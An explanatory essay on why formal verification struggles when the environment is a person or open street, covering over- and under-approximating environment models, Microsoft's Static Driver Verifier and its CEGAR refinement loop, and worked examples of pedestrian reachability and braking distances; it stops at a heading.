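# Why formal verification struggles when the environment is a person or an open-world scene

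## What a verifier checks and where the environment enters

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, such as a computer program, a circuit or a vehicle's controller, meets a precisely stated requirement. Testing tries a system on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input. Chip designers use formal verification routinely, and researchers have applied it to operating systems, compilers and network protocols. The work used to be slow. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. AI agents can now write such proofs. In OSS-Verify, a joint project of Anthropic and Theorem, an agent worked through 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries and found hundreds of bugs, while a separate program checked its proofs.

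Every proof of this kind relies on a description of the system's surroundings and holds only if they behave as the description allows. Programmers can describe the surroundings of a device driver (the software that operates a printer or a disk) fairly well, because the operating system reaches the driver through a fixed set of calls. Nobody has a comparable description of a person crossing a road. Making proofs easier to produce does not provide that description, and Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has already moved from finding proofs to deciding what to prove.

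### System, environment and property

A verifier takes three inputs. In the notation of Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2020), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, S is a model of the system, E is a model of its environment, and Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the property that the system must have. The verifier returns "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E and "no" if it does not. A compact way to write the claim is

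S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

where ∥ means that system and environment run side by side and ⊨ means "satisfies". Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, uses the same formula with other letters, and explains that engineers write E down in order to make their assumptions about the environment explicit. For a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system. For a self-driving car it has to cover traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings.

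*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) introduced the standard illustration, an automatic emergency braking system, which Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry adopted. A camera films the road in front of the ego vehicle, the car under verification. A neural network detects obstacles in the images. The controller uses the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed to decide whether to brake. The rest of the vehicle, which control engineers call the plant, then slows down or keeps going. This changes the distance, so the next image is different and the controller has to decide again.

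All of these parts belong to S. The environment E contains the other vehicles, the pedestrians, the objects on the road, and the driver, who is in the car but is not part of the system being verified. The system and environment form a closed loop in which each acts on the other and neither's behavior is fixed in advance.

Informally, Φ is the requirement to keep a safe distance. Dreossi and colleagues make it exact in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time:

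G<sub>[0,T]</sub> (dist(t) ≥ τ)

G means "at every moment", here from time 0 to time T, and τ is the smallest acceptable distance, 5 metres in the example. The formula constrains what the whole loop does and contains no term for the camera or the neural network. Such a constraint is easier to write down than a definition of what counts as a pedestrian in a picture.

### What "yes" and "no" deliver

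A "yes" means that the distance never falls below τ in any run, however the environment behaves within the limits of E. There are too many runs to check one at a time. A single colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible values, and the camera delivers a stream of images. A proof therefore has to reason about whole sets of runs.

A verifier's "yes" applies only to the model. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the environment model and the real world the model gap, and points out that even a flawless machine-checked proof does not narrow it. A fuller description of the world has the same problem, because it is also a model and someone would have to show that it omits nothing relevant.

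When a verifier returns "no", it usually also returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system and environment in which the property fails. In the braking example, a counterexample consists of an initial state (the car's starting speed and distance) and a sequence of inputs (the camera's pictures) that lead to the gap shrinking below 5 metres. An engineer can replay the run and look for the fault. Some tools, including the method of Dreossi and colleagues, only search for counterexamples, and finding none does not prove that the property holds.

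### Why a generous model is safe to trust

The designer of an emergency brake does not know what a pedestrian will do next. The traditional way to handle this is a nondeterministic model, which lists what may happen next without assigning probabilities. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out, and the verifier must check both cases.

Designers usually make the list too long on purpose. A model that allows every real behaviour, and usually some that never occur, is an over-approximation. It spares them the detailed knowledge that an exact model would need, and its "yes" still counts. To see why, let R stand for the real environment, write Runs(S, E) for the set of all joint runs of S and E, and treat Φ as the set of acceptable runs. Then:

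- Runs(S, R) ⊆ Runs(S, E): every run that can really happen is also a run of the model.
- Runs(S, E) ⊆ Φ: every run of the model is acceptable.
- Therefore Runs(S, R) ⊆ Φ: every run that can really happen is acceptable.

A verification method is sound when the properties it proves also hold in reality. The verifier proves that Runs(S, E) ⊆ Φ, meaning that every run of the system S in the modeled environment E satisfies the specification Φ. It cannot prove that Runs(S, R) ⊆ Runs(S, E), because the real environment R has no formal description. That inclusion is a factual claim about pedestrians or operating systems, and it needs support from outside the proof.

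A violation found in the model does not imply a fault in the real system. Suppose the verifier finds a run in Runs(S, E) that lies outside Φ. If the run also belongs to Runs(S, R), the system has a real fault. Otherwise, it is one of the extra runs that the generous model allows, and the counterexample is spurious. The verifier's output does not distinguish the two cases.

Grumberg (2022), in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, gives a step-by-step test for showing that a larger model allows every behavior of a smaller one. The test pairs states of the two models, starting with their initial states. Paired states must agree on every fact that the property being checked can refer to, and whenever the smaller model can step to a new state, the larger one must be able to step to a state paired with it. If such a pairing exists, every property of the form "on all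 runs, ..." that is true of the larger model is also true of the smaller.

Grumberg's example of the failed converse is an American traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. The model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". The real light passes from green to yellow, so the model needs a step from "go" to "go", and nothing prevents that step from repeating forever. The property "red always comes round again" therefore fails in the model, even though it holds for the real light.

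The restriction to "all runs" properties matters because an over-approximation might satisfy a property such as "the driver can always still regain control" only through a behaviour that never occurs, which would make the "yes" worthless. In *Module Checking*, Kupferman and Vardi (1996) studied this kind of difference for open systems, whose behaviour depends on an environment, and argued that a correct check has to consider arbitrary environments. Ordinary model checking (an automatic search through a model's states) already gives the right answer for requirements on individual runs, but the problem is in general much harder for requirements about which possibilities stay open.

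The traffic light has a full three-state model, so a computer can replay a suspicious run on it and, if the run proves impossible, refine the merged model to exclude it. Street traffic is harder to verify in this respect because it has no full model to check a run against.

### A pedestrian in three states

A toy version of the braking problem shows both kinds of counterexample. The pedestrian is on the pavement, at the kerb or in the lane. In each tick of time, a real pedestrian on the pavement can stay there or move to the kerb, but can't reach the lane. A pedestrian at the kerb can stay or move to either of the other places, and one in the lane can stay or return to the kerb.

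The car is either moving or stationary. At each tick, the controller reads the pedestrian's position, which determines whether the car moves at the next tick. At the start, the pedestrian is on the pavement and the car is moving. Φ is the requirement that the car never moves while the pedestrian is in the lane.

One possible controller brakes only when it reads "lane". In one run, the pedestrian goes from pavement to kerb to lane. When the pedestrian arrives in the lane, the controller's last reading is still "kerb", so the car is still moving and Φ fails. Every step in this run can really happen, so the run is a true counterexample and the controller is faulty.

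If the environment model is slightly too permissive and includes one extra transition, from the pavement straight to the lane, the verifier can return a shorter run in which the pedestrian jumps in front of a moving car at the first tick. This counterexample is spurious, but a verifier that looks for the shortest violation will report it first, and an engineer who dismisses it as absurd may miss the real fault that the longer run reveals.

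The obvious repair is to brake at "kerb" as well as "lane". The repaired controller is safe in reality, because if the car is moving at any tick after the start, the reading one tick earlier was "pavement", and a real pedestrian who was on the pavement one tick ago is now on the pavement or at the kerb, not in the lane. The verifier still rejects this controller because the generous model allows a jump from pavement to lane, which leads to a violation. In fact, the model allows the pedestrian to be in the lane at the next tick from any position, so the only controller that passes is one that never releases the brake.

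### Models that leave something out

The opposite mistake is an under-approximation, a model that omits some real behaviours. For example, a model might leave out the pedestrian's step from kerb to lane, on the assumption that people wait for cars to pass. The modelled pedestrian then never reaches the lane, so the verifier returns "yes" for the faulty controller, which brakes only at "lane", and the proof contains no error. With an under-approximation, an engineer can trust a "no" but not a "yes", because every run of the smaller model is also a run of the real environment.

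| Moves in the model | Controller that brakes at "lane" only | Controller that brakes at "kerb" or "lane" |
|---|---|---|
| The real moves | No, with a true counterexample | Yes, correctly |
| The real moves plus pavement to lane | No, with true and spurious counterexamples | No, with spurious counterexamples only |
| The real moves minus kerb to lane | Yes, wrongly | Yes, correctly |

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, describe both kinds of approximation as ways to limit errors to one type, either erroneous counterexamples or mistaken proofs. They call an erroneous counterexample a false negative and a mistaken proof a false positive. People who hunt for bugs generally use "false positive" the opposite way, to mean a false alarm.

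Wrong assumptions have left bugs in verified software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. One system, Chapar, implemented algorithms that assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can drop or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update again and overwrite a newer one. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves.

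Lim and colleagues give a small example in which the environment is the client code that calls a library. The library opens a stream of bytes, reads from it and closes it. When the environment is a test program that reads only once, OSS-Verify can prove that nothing crashes for any input up to 64 megabytes. But a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream makes the library read 16 bytes past the end. Letting clients make any calls in any order causes false alarms, since a client that reads before opening a stream will crash even though the library is not at fault. Such calls are physically possible, but the verifier can ignore them because they violate a contract between library and client, and pedestrians are not bound by any such contract.

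An environment model can also allow behaviour that is impossible in reality while omitting behaviour that is possible. For example, it may let pedestrians jump from pavement to lane but include no cyclists. A violation found using this model may then be spurious, and a proof of safety may not hold on a real road.

### Three difficulties with people and streets

In a July 2016 white paper, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry explained why models of the environment are hard to write. They revised it in 2017, with rush-hour traffic as the example, and again in 2020, before a journal version followed in 2022. The 2020 version divides the problem into three challenges. One is fidelity, because a purely nondeterministic model of traffic is likely to produce too many spurious counterexamples to be useful, while a probabilistic model needs distributions that engineers can only estimate. Another is unknown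 variables, because an open street, unlike a device driver's interface, may have no complete list of the things that can affect the car. The third is human behaviour, which is variable and uncertain. A model learned from records of it depends on the quality of the data and on the features its designers chose.

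## Device drivers: verification across a fixed interface

Device drivers, like cars, work in surroundings that their designers do not control, yet they are one of software verification's main industrial successes. Drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can bring down the whole computer. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) attributes 85% of system crashes in Windows XP to driver bugs. Static Driver Verifier (SDV), which Microsoft supplied to programmers who write Windows drivers, analyses a driver's source code without running it and tries to prove that the driver can never break the kernel's rules of use.

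### Driver, kernel model and rules

In the formula S ∥ E ⊨ Φ, S is the driver's C code, and E is a model of Windows that the SDV team wrote by hand, also in C. One part of the model, the harness, calls the driver's routines as the operating system would. The other part consists of stubs, which are short stand-ins for the kernel functions that a driver can call. For example, the Windows function IoAllocateAdapterChannel can succeed, or it can fail for lack of resources. Its stub allocates nothing and returns either success or failure, and the verifier has to consider both at every call. Ball and colleagues describe the model as hostile to the driver, because it includes stressful cases such as kernel calls that fail repeatedly.

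Φ is a rule about the kernel interface. For example, a driver must alternate between acquiring and releasing each spin lock, which stops two parts of the system from changing the same data at once. SDV expresses this rule as a state machine with two states, "locked" and "unlocked", and an error that occurs if the driver acquires a lock it already holds or releases one it does not hold. The tool inserts this machine into the driver's code and checks whether any run can reach the error. The rules cover only how the driver interacts with the kernel, so a printer driver could satisfy all of them and still be unable to print.

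The generous model exposed bugs that testing had missed. In the Windows XP parallel port driver, which had been through code reviews and extensive testing, SDV found a path on which the driver signals to the kernel twice that it has finished with the same request. By the second signal, the kernel may have given the request's memory to another part of the system. The fault appears only if the user undocks a laptop while the operating system is closing the port.

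### How refinement removes a false alarm

A driver has too many states for a verifier to search directly, so SDV simplifies it first. The simplified program is an over-approximation of the driver, so a proof about it also holds for the driver, but a counterexample may be spurious. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses each false alarm to improve the simplification. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the method for hardware, and Microsoft's SLAM project did the same independently for C programs. SLAM became SDV's engine. It works in a loop:

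1. Abstract. The tool turns the C program into a Boolean program, which has the same branches, loops and calls but keeps only a few true-or-false facts about the data, such as "x > 0". Where a branch depends on a fact that the tool does not track, the Boolean program may go either way.
2. Check. A model checker explores every state of the Boolean program. If none of them is the error, the driver obeys the rule.
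3. Validate. If the error is reachable, the tool takes the path that leads there and works out whether any input could make the C program follow it. If so, it reports a defect.
4. Refine. If no input could, the tool finds a fact that explains why, adds it to the list of tracked facts and returns to the first step.

Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010), in *SLAM2*, illustrate the loop with a short program. Without its declarations and brackets, it reads:

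```
x := y
x := x + 1
if a > 0 then a := a + 1
if x = y + 2 then ERROR
```

The sign := stores a value and = tests for equality. After the first two lines, x equals y + 1, so the last test always fails and the program never reaches ERROR. But if the first abstraction tracks no facts about x, y or a, it allows each test to either pass or fail, and the model checker returns a path that skips the third line and enters the error branch.

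To validate this path, the tool works backwards from ERROR and determines at each step what must have been true for the program to get there. When it goes back past an assignment, it replaces the variable with the value the program stores in it.

| Going back past | What must be true before this step |
|---|---|
| the test x = y + 2, which succeeds | x = y + 2 |
| the test a > 0, which fails | x = y + 2, and a is not above 0 |
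| x := x + 1 | x + 1 = y + 2, and a is not above 0 |
| x := y | y + 1 = y + 2, and a is not above 0 |

No value of y satisfies y + 1 = y + 2, so no input can make the program follow this path. The tool adds the fact "x = y + 2" to the list because it turned into the impossible equation. The tool ignores the condition on a, which plays no part in the contradiction.

The second Boolean program has one variable, b, which records whether x = y + 2. SLAM2, the improved engine, treats the two assignments as a single block and calculates that b is false afterward for every y. The last test now depends on b, so the error branch cannot be reached and the check ends in a proof. The original SLAM handled each statement separately and would also have needed to track whether x = y + 1, because knowing only that x differs from y + 2 does not determine whether x + 1 equals y + 2.

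Checking real drivers requires tracking surprisingly few facts. In the 2006 tests on 26 sample drivers, Ball and colleagues found that the tool tracked about eight at each point in the program. The loop ran an average of 5.6 times per completed check, with a median of two.

However, the loop may never finish. In theory, every round rules out at least the latest false path, but a program can have infinitely many states, so there may always be another false path. In practice, the engine also takes shortcuts that can bring the same false path back, and it sometimes stops without an answer. SDV stops any check that exceeds its time or memory limits. A check can therefore end in a proof, a validated error path, or no useful result.

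### The SLAM2 evaluation

Ball and colleagues count as false alarms both reported defects that are not bugs in the driver and checks that end without a useful result. Counting the second group is unusual, since the developer receives no bug report. They do so because when a check runs out of time or memory, the last error path it examined was one that the tool had proved false.

By this definition, the false alarm rate fell from 25.7% with the original engine to under 4% with SLAM2 for drivers using the Windows Driver Model (WDM), an older and more complicated interface. The SLAM2 test checked each of 69 drivers against 83 properties, for a total of 5,727 checks. For drivers using the newer, simpler Kernel-Mode Driver Framework (KMDF), the rate was under 0.05% on a separate set of 5,202 checks.

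The results for WDM drivers show where the improvement came from:

| | SDV 1.6, original SLAM | SDV 2.0, original SLAM | SDV 2.0, SLAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 4,692 | 5,727 | 5,727 |
| Checks without a useful result | 285 (6%) | 123 (2.1%) | 187 (3.3%) |
| Reported defects | 157 | 564 | 512 |
| False ones among them | 31 (19.7%) | 51 (9.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Sum of the two percentages | 25.7% | 11.1% | 3.7% |
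| Both kinds as a share of all checks | 6.7% | 3.0% | 3.3% |

The 25.7% figure adds a percentage of checks to a percentage of reported defects, so it is not a share of any single total. It also comes from an older release with fewer rules and a cruder model of Windows. The sum falls to 11.1% when the original engine runs with the new rules and model. Measured as a share of all checks, the two engines' results hardly differ in the new release.

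SLAM2 was still much better for developers, because it reported only 2 false defects, compared with 51 from the original engine. Its proofs were also more trustworthy. In 64 checks, SLAM2 ran out of time or memory where the original engine had returned a pass, but Ball and colleagues have strong evidence that the original engine reached those passes by wrongly excluding some of the driver's runs.

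The older release reported 300 defects in KMDF drivers, of which 75 were false. The new release reported 271, and none was false with either engine. Ball and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to a better environment model and better rules.

The false alarm rate determined how Microsoft could use the tool. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) cites a criteria document from the winter of 2002–2003 that allowed one false error in every four reports. Developers can tolerate that rate in a tool they run by choice. If a driver must pass the tool before release, a false report delays a correct driver while someone shows that the tool is mistaken. With SLAM2, the rate was low enough for Microsoft to make SDV a required check for its own Windows 7 drivers.

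Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011) report in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* that SDV found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, even though it ran after all the other tools in that development cycle. By their count, 90% of the defects that SDV 2.0 reported in WDM drivers were real, compared with 99.6% in the SLAM2 evaluation.

### What the model of Windows cost

The work was slow even though Microsoft was modelling its own operating system. The WDM interface had more than 800 functions by 2004. The first sixty or so rules took over three years to write, and kernel experts often disagreed about the details of power management and of adding and removing devices. A senior manager remarked that writing the rules required a PhD, although software engineers and interns later learned to do it. The effort was worthwhile because one set of rules and one model work for all the thousands of drivers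 that use the same interface.

CEGAR could not correct mistakes in the model of Windows. It checks a suspicious path against the code of the driver, the harness and the stubs, but never against Windows itself. If a stub returns an answer that the real kernel would never give, the path passes validation and the developer receives a false report. Of the 65 reported defects that Ball and colleagues investigated in WDM drivers in 2006, 12 were false, and they attribute nearly all such errors to the kernel model, the harness and the rules. For example, the harness might call routines in any order when Windows always calls a certain one first. The team corrected these mistakes by hand, with the help of kernel experts.

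An assumption about Windows could also hide real bugs. *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral* (Lal and Qadeer, 2014) describes the engine that replaced SLAM in Windows 8.1. SLAM had assumed that two pointers (stored memory addresses) supplied by the environment never refer to the same location. The new engine dropped this assumption. In a test on 59 difficult drivers, this exposed 88 more real defects and produced 7 false alarms.

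Two of these cases are similar in that the driver's code alone doesn't show whether the reported defect is real. In one, a driver deletes an object through a pointer that, in Windows, always points to the object the driver must not delete, so the defect is real. In the other, a driver completes two requests through two pointers, and the report is correct only if both point to the same request. SDV's experts knew that the two requests are always different, so they classed the report as false.

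Drivers without an environment model show most directly how much work modelling takes. SDV had models for general-purpose, storage and networking drivers, but none for several other classes, including audio and camera drivers. *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* (Lahiri, Lal and colleagues, 2020) estimates that modelling a new class takes several weeks to months, in close contact with experts. Even an existing model may not suit a new property. Many stubs could return a null pointer at any time, which caused no problems until the team began to check for null-pointer errors and got numerous false alarms.

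Lahiri and colleagues therefore tried to infer reasonable behaviour of the environment automatically, using a method they call angelic verification. The verifier can start at any procedure in the driver and lets that procedure's inputs take any value. When it finds a failing path, it looks for a simple condition on the inputs that would prevent the failure. If it finds one, it suppresses the alarm and keeps the condition as an assumption, unless the condition contradicts earlier assumptions or would make part of the code unreachable. In those cases, it reports the path.

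Suppose one procedure frees the memory at address x and then writes to address y. The write is an error if x and y are the same address, so the tool assumes they differ and reports no bug. A second procedure calls the first and then frees x again if a flag is on. The only input condition that prevents this double free is that the flag is never on, but then the programmer would have had no reason to write an instruction that never runs, so the tool reports a bug.

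Microsoft ran the new checks on nearly a thousand drivers and found 112 real bugs, while the tool suppressed tens of thousands of false error paths. On a standard set of 192 drivers, 58 of the 61 null-pointer reports were correct. But angelic verification cannot prove that a driver is free of such bugs, because a suppressed alarm is a real bug if Windows does pass the same address twice. The tool also works without the harness, so it misses faults that need several calls in sequence. Lahiri and colleagues present the checks as a way to find more bugs and do not claim full coverage.

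### Current status

Microsoft has replaced SDV with CodeQL, which treats code as a database that programmers can search for particular patterns and behaviours. According to Microsoft's *Using Static Driver Verifier to Find Defects in Windows Drivers*, the development kit for Windows 11 version 24H2 does not include SDV, and programmers who still want it have to install an older kit from October 2023. *Announcing Updated Static Analysis Requirement for Windows Driver Certification* (Eze, 2025) explains that certification of new Windows drivers also uses CodeQL, although Microsoft still supports SDV on older products.

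### Three conditions that a fixed interface supplies

SDV worked because the variables at the boundary between driver and kernel could be listed completely, the kernel's side of the interface was documented, and the tool could check any counterexample against the program's source code.

Programmers can list every way Windows affects a driver, because it does so only by calling the driver's routines, passing them values and answering the driver's calls to the kernel. The list's completeness still depends on assumptions. Static Driver Verifier (SDV) assumes that the driver never reads or writes memory at stray addresses, which would bypass the interface. It also follows one thread at a time, so it misses faults that arise when several threads interleave.

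A Windows device driver interacts with Windows, whose documentation lets a modeller correct the environment model with some confidence. Lahiri and colleagues give a small example involving interrupt levels. A processor's interrupt level determines what may interrupt it, and kernel functions may run only at certain levels. The documentation already stated these levels, so one person wrote most of the 476 rules in about a month. The check produced three false alarms, two because the tool used a starting level of −1. The real levels run from 0 to 31, and restricting the model to that range removed both.

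Besides the documentation, the SDV team could read the Windows source code and question the people who had written it. In 2003 an intern experimented with deriving the kernel model from the real code. Microsoft could also change the interface. When a rule for the newer driver framework was awkward to express, the framework's designers tried to rework that part of the framework.

CEGAR can refine its abstraction of S automatically because the exact text of S is available throughout. In the short program, the tool could show that no input leads to ERROR because it could calculate backwards through every line.

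In the emergency braking example, only the car has such a text. If a counterexample has the pedestrian jump from the pavement into the lane, an engineer can replay the controller's part exactly, but no calculation can prove the jump impossible. Finding such a jump in traffic recordings would show that it can happen, but not finding one wouldn't rule it out.

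## Why allowing every possible behaviour fails on the road

No calculation can rule out a pedestrian's sudden step into the road, so an engineer who wants a sound proof has to leave it in the model. Windows drivers could tolerate that sort of generosity. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expect traffic to be different, because the vehicles around an automated car can behave in so many ways that a purely nondeterministic model might always contain an accident. Written out in steps, the argument is:

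1. A sound model must include everything that road users can physically do.
2. A nondeterministic model gives rare acts and common acts equal standing.
3. From almost any state in which a car is doing something useful, some act in the model forces a collision.
4. The verifier therefore answers "no" for every usable car, and the "no" tells engineers nothing.

### What a sound model has to include

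A sound model does not need to include everything that road users can physically do, because it can leave out acts that nobody will ever perform. For example, a model could exclude pedestrians who sprint at passing buses, and a proof based on that model would hold as long as no pedestrian did this.

Engineers still fall back on physical limits because nobody can say in advance which possible acts will never occur. A limit based on how fast people can run holds whatever they intend, but a tighter limit needs evidence because it assumes something about their behaviour. Without that evidence, engineers can only trust a model to be complete if it allows everything that is physically possible.

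### Equal standing for rare acts

A nondeterministic model by definition ignores likelihood, so it treats a pedestrian who leaps in front of the bumper the same as one who waits at the kerb. A requirement such as "the car never hits anyone" fails if a single run violates it, however unlikely that run is.

Allowing every possible behaviour was an advantage for device drivers, because it exposed rare faults such as the one in the parallel port driver. A device driver can respond correctly to every event in the model because its code can check what happened before acting, whereas a moving car needs time and distance to respond. Including rare acts in the model is a problem only when the system has no good response to them, so the argument that this approach fails on the road depends mainly on whether such acts exist in almost every driving state.

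### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a pedestrian stands 1.5 m from the path of an approaching car. The pedestrian may set off at any moment at up to 2 m/s, and so can enter the car's path 0.75 seconds later. The car is 5 m long, cannot swerve, and takes 0.5 seconds to react before braking at 5 m/s².

If the property Φ forbade all contact, even a parked car would fail, because a person could walk into it. Φ therefore forbids contact only while the car is moving. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) call this weaker requirement passive motion safety in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*.

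When the pedestrian sets off, the car has three ways to satisfy Φ:

- It can come to rest within 0.75 seconds. After the reaction time, 0.25 seconds of braking remain, which removes 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 m/s. A car travelling at 1.25 m/s or less can always do this.
- It can stop before it reaches the pedestrian's line of travel. At speed v, stopping takes 0.5v + v²/10 metres.
- It can carry on and clear the line within 0.75 seconds. If its front is d metres short of the line, it has to travel d + 5 metres, so d can be at most 0.75v − 5.

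At 10 m/s, the car needs 15 m to stop, and it can clear the line in time only if its front is within 2.5 m of it. Between 15 m and 2.5 m from the line, the car can neither stop before the line nor clear it in time. It takes 1.25 seconds to cover this stretch, and if a pedestrian sets off during that time, the moving car can hit them.

Driving faster does not close the gap, because the stretch is v²/10 − v/4 + 5 metres long, which is never less than about 4.8 m. A verifier can therefore approve the car only if it passes at walking pace, 1.25 m/s or less. At 1.25 m/s, driving down a 500-metre street with people standing along the kerb would take 6 minutes 40 seconds, compared with 50 seconds at 10 m/s.

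More room between the pedestrian and the car's path helps. At 10 m/s, the car can last stop in time when it is 15 m short of the line. If it continues from there, it has to travel 20 m to get its rear bumper clear. That takes 2 seconds, in which the pedestrian can walk 4 m, so the car needs 4 m of clearance. The same reasoning gives the clearance for other speeds. Below about 7 m/s, stopping before the pedestrian arrives requires less clearance than continuing.

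| Speed of the car | Stopping distance | Clearance needed from the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.5 m |
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 3 m |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 4 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 5.5 m |

These results depend heavily on the cap of 2 m/s, which is well below how fast a healthy adult can run. A pedestrian who can move at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in 0.5 seconds, before the brakes begin to act, so the car cannot pass at any speed.

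### How the reachable set grows

A verifier can treat the same problem geometrically by computing the pedestrian's reachable set, which is every position the pedestrian could occupy at a given time, and checking that the car stays out of it. For someone who can walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s, the set after t seconds is a disc with a radius of 2t metres. Doubling the time quadruples the disc's area, from about 13 m² after one second to 50 m² after two and 201 m² after four.

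Reachable sets grow faster for vehicles because the limit on a vehicle is its acceleration. Orzechowski and colleagues start from a disc that moves at the vehicle's current velocity and whose radius grows as ½at², where a is the maximum acceleration. With their value of 10 m/s², the radius is 5 m after one second, 20 m after two and 80 m after four, so the disc's area grows sixteenfold each time the duration doubles.

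The verifier has to look ahead at least until the car could have stopped, so the set of positions a pedestrian could reach grows with the car's speed. In the kerb example, a car at 10 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to stop, and the pedestrian's disc then has a radius of 5 m. At 20 m/s, the car needs 4.5 seconds and the disc's radius is 9 m.

In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023) calculated such sets for nine seconds ahead, using recordings of pedestrians at a large junction in Tianjin, China. With a conventional method, which uses every recorded path that starts near the pedestrian's position, the sets averaged 652, 868 and 1,345 m² in three test situations, compared with about 1,018 m² for the 2 m/s disc after the same time.

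Their motivating example is a pedestrian on a zebra crossing with an automated vehicle approaching from each side. The conventional set covers so much road that neither vehicle can proceed. This example is only an illustration, which the study did not test with vehicles. To shrink the sets, Söderlund and colleagues sorted the recordings by behaviour and used only those that matched what the pedestrian was doing. In the first situation, the set for a pedestrian about to cross to the right averaged 141 m², compared with 652 m².

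On longer forecasts, the smaller sets contained the pedestrian's true position about 91% of the time, compared with about 98% for the conventional sets. Even the conventional sets were therefore not complete over-approximations, so a set can be large enough to block a junction and still miss some real movements. The method's guarantee assumes that the recordings include the most extreme movements a pedestrian might make, and a few pedestrians evidently went beyond them.

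### When the system can always escape

Some systems have a safe response to everything a permissive model allows the environment to do. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, modelled the encounter as a game between two independent players. The intruder can change course, and the proof has to cover its worst possible choices. They proved that, from certain starting positions, the pilot's aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision.

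The proof needs a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre. As Cleaveland and colleagues point out, no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable than one's own. The kerb example has the same imbalance, because a pedestrian can set off within a single step while a car at 10 m/s needs 15 m to stop. Only distance can make up for this. Aircraft usually have enough of it, but cars routinely pass within a metre or two of people and each other, so the claim that some act forces a collision is much stronger for a city street than for open sky.

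In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues checked a program from Bosch and Cariad that decides when a car on a motorway should accelerate, brake or change lanes. In their traffic model, each of the other cars can choose a new acceleration every second, from braking at 8 m/s² to speeding up at 6 m/s², and can begin a lane change or abandon one halfway. But the model excludes what they call "excessively malicious behavior". The other cars may act only in ways that would let the automated car avoid a crash by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s².

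With that exclusion, a collision in the model means that the planning program missed a way to avoid it. The checks found two safety-relevant faults in development versions of the software. Because they produced useful results even though the traffic model was nondeterministic throughout, the problem lies in allowing behaviour that makes a collision unavoidable, rather than in nondeterminism itself.

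### Four kinds of unhelpful counterexample

Engineers may dismiss a counterexample for different reasons, and "spurious" properly describes only one of them.

| Kind | Example | Can it really happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | A pedestrian jumps from the pavement to the middle of the lane in an instant | No |
| Possible but very rare | An adult who has seen the car runs in front of it anyway | Yes |
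| Unavoidable by any driver | A child runs out from behind a parked van, 3 m ahead | Yes |
| Caused by someone else's fault | A driver ignores a red light and hits the car from the side | Yes |

One run can fit several of these descriptions. The driver who ignores the red light may also be doing something rare that nobody could have countered.

Whether a collision is unavoidable depends on the moment being assessed. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) defines the minimal backward reachable set as the states from which every available control action leads to a given outcome, such as a crash. In the kerb example at 10 m/s, a car whose front is 10 m from the line is in that set if the pedestrian sets off at full speed. Two seconds earlier, the car was not in the set because it could still have slowed down. The collision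 is therefore unavoidable only if the car's later speed is taken as given.

A 2021 German law requires automated vehicles to have an accident prevention system, and sets out what the system must do when some harm is unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues argue that complying with the law requires a formal way to determine whether a collision can be avoided. They also replace the requirement "never cause a collision in traffic" with "never be in a collision", because the original is hard to write in temporal logic, where "cause" has no definition. The new requirement ignores fault, so a car violates it whether it hits someone or someone else hits it.

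Very little of the behaviour in the kerb example is spurious in the strict sense. The model lets the pedestrian reach 2 m/s instantly, which nobody can do. If the pedestrian instead takes half a second to reach full speed, covering the 1.5 m takes one second, and the car can pass at 2.5 m/s. This is twice the speed approved before, but still far below 10 m/s. A person could do everything in the remaining counterexamples, and a car that passes at 10 m/s with 1.5 m to spare really could hit someone.

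Some of the counterexamples that generous traffic models produce are therefore wrongly called spurious, because they describe runs that could happen. Refinement of the kind that SLAM automated works by showing that a run cannot happen, so it cannot rule out runs that are merely rare, unavoidable or someone else's fault. Excluding those requires somebody to decide which risks are acceptable and who is responsible for what, and that decision changes the property or adds an assumption about the environment. The complaint that these models produce too many counterexamples still holds in practice, because a requirement that no human driver could meet will reject every car that drives like a human.

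### Counting false alarms in ACAS X

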